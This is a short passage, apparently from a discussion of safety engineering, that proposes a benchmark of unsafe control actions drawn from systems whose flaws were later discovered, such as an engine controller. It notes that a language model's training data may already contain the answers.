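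Researchers could build a benchmark from systems whose flaws have since been discovered, with several expert teams agreeing on the unsafe control actions for each. It could test human analysts as well as software. The engine controller would be an obvious first entry because its hidden flaws and the later shutdowns are documented, although a language model's training data may already include that information.
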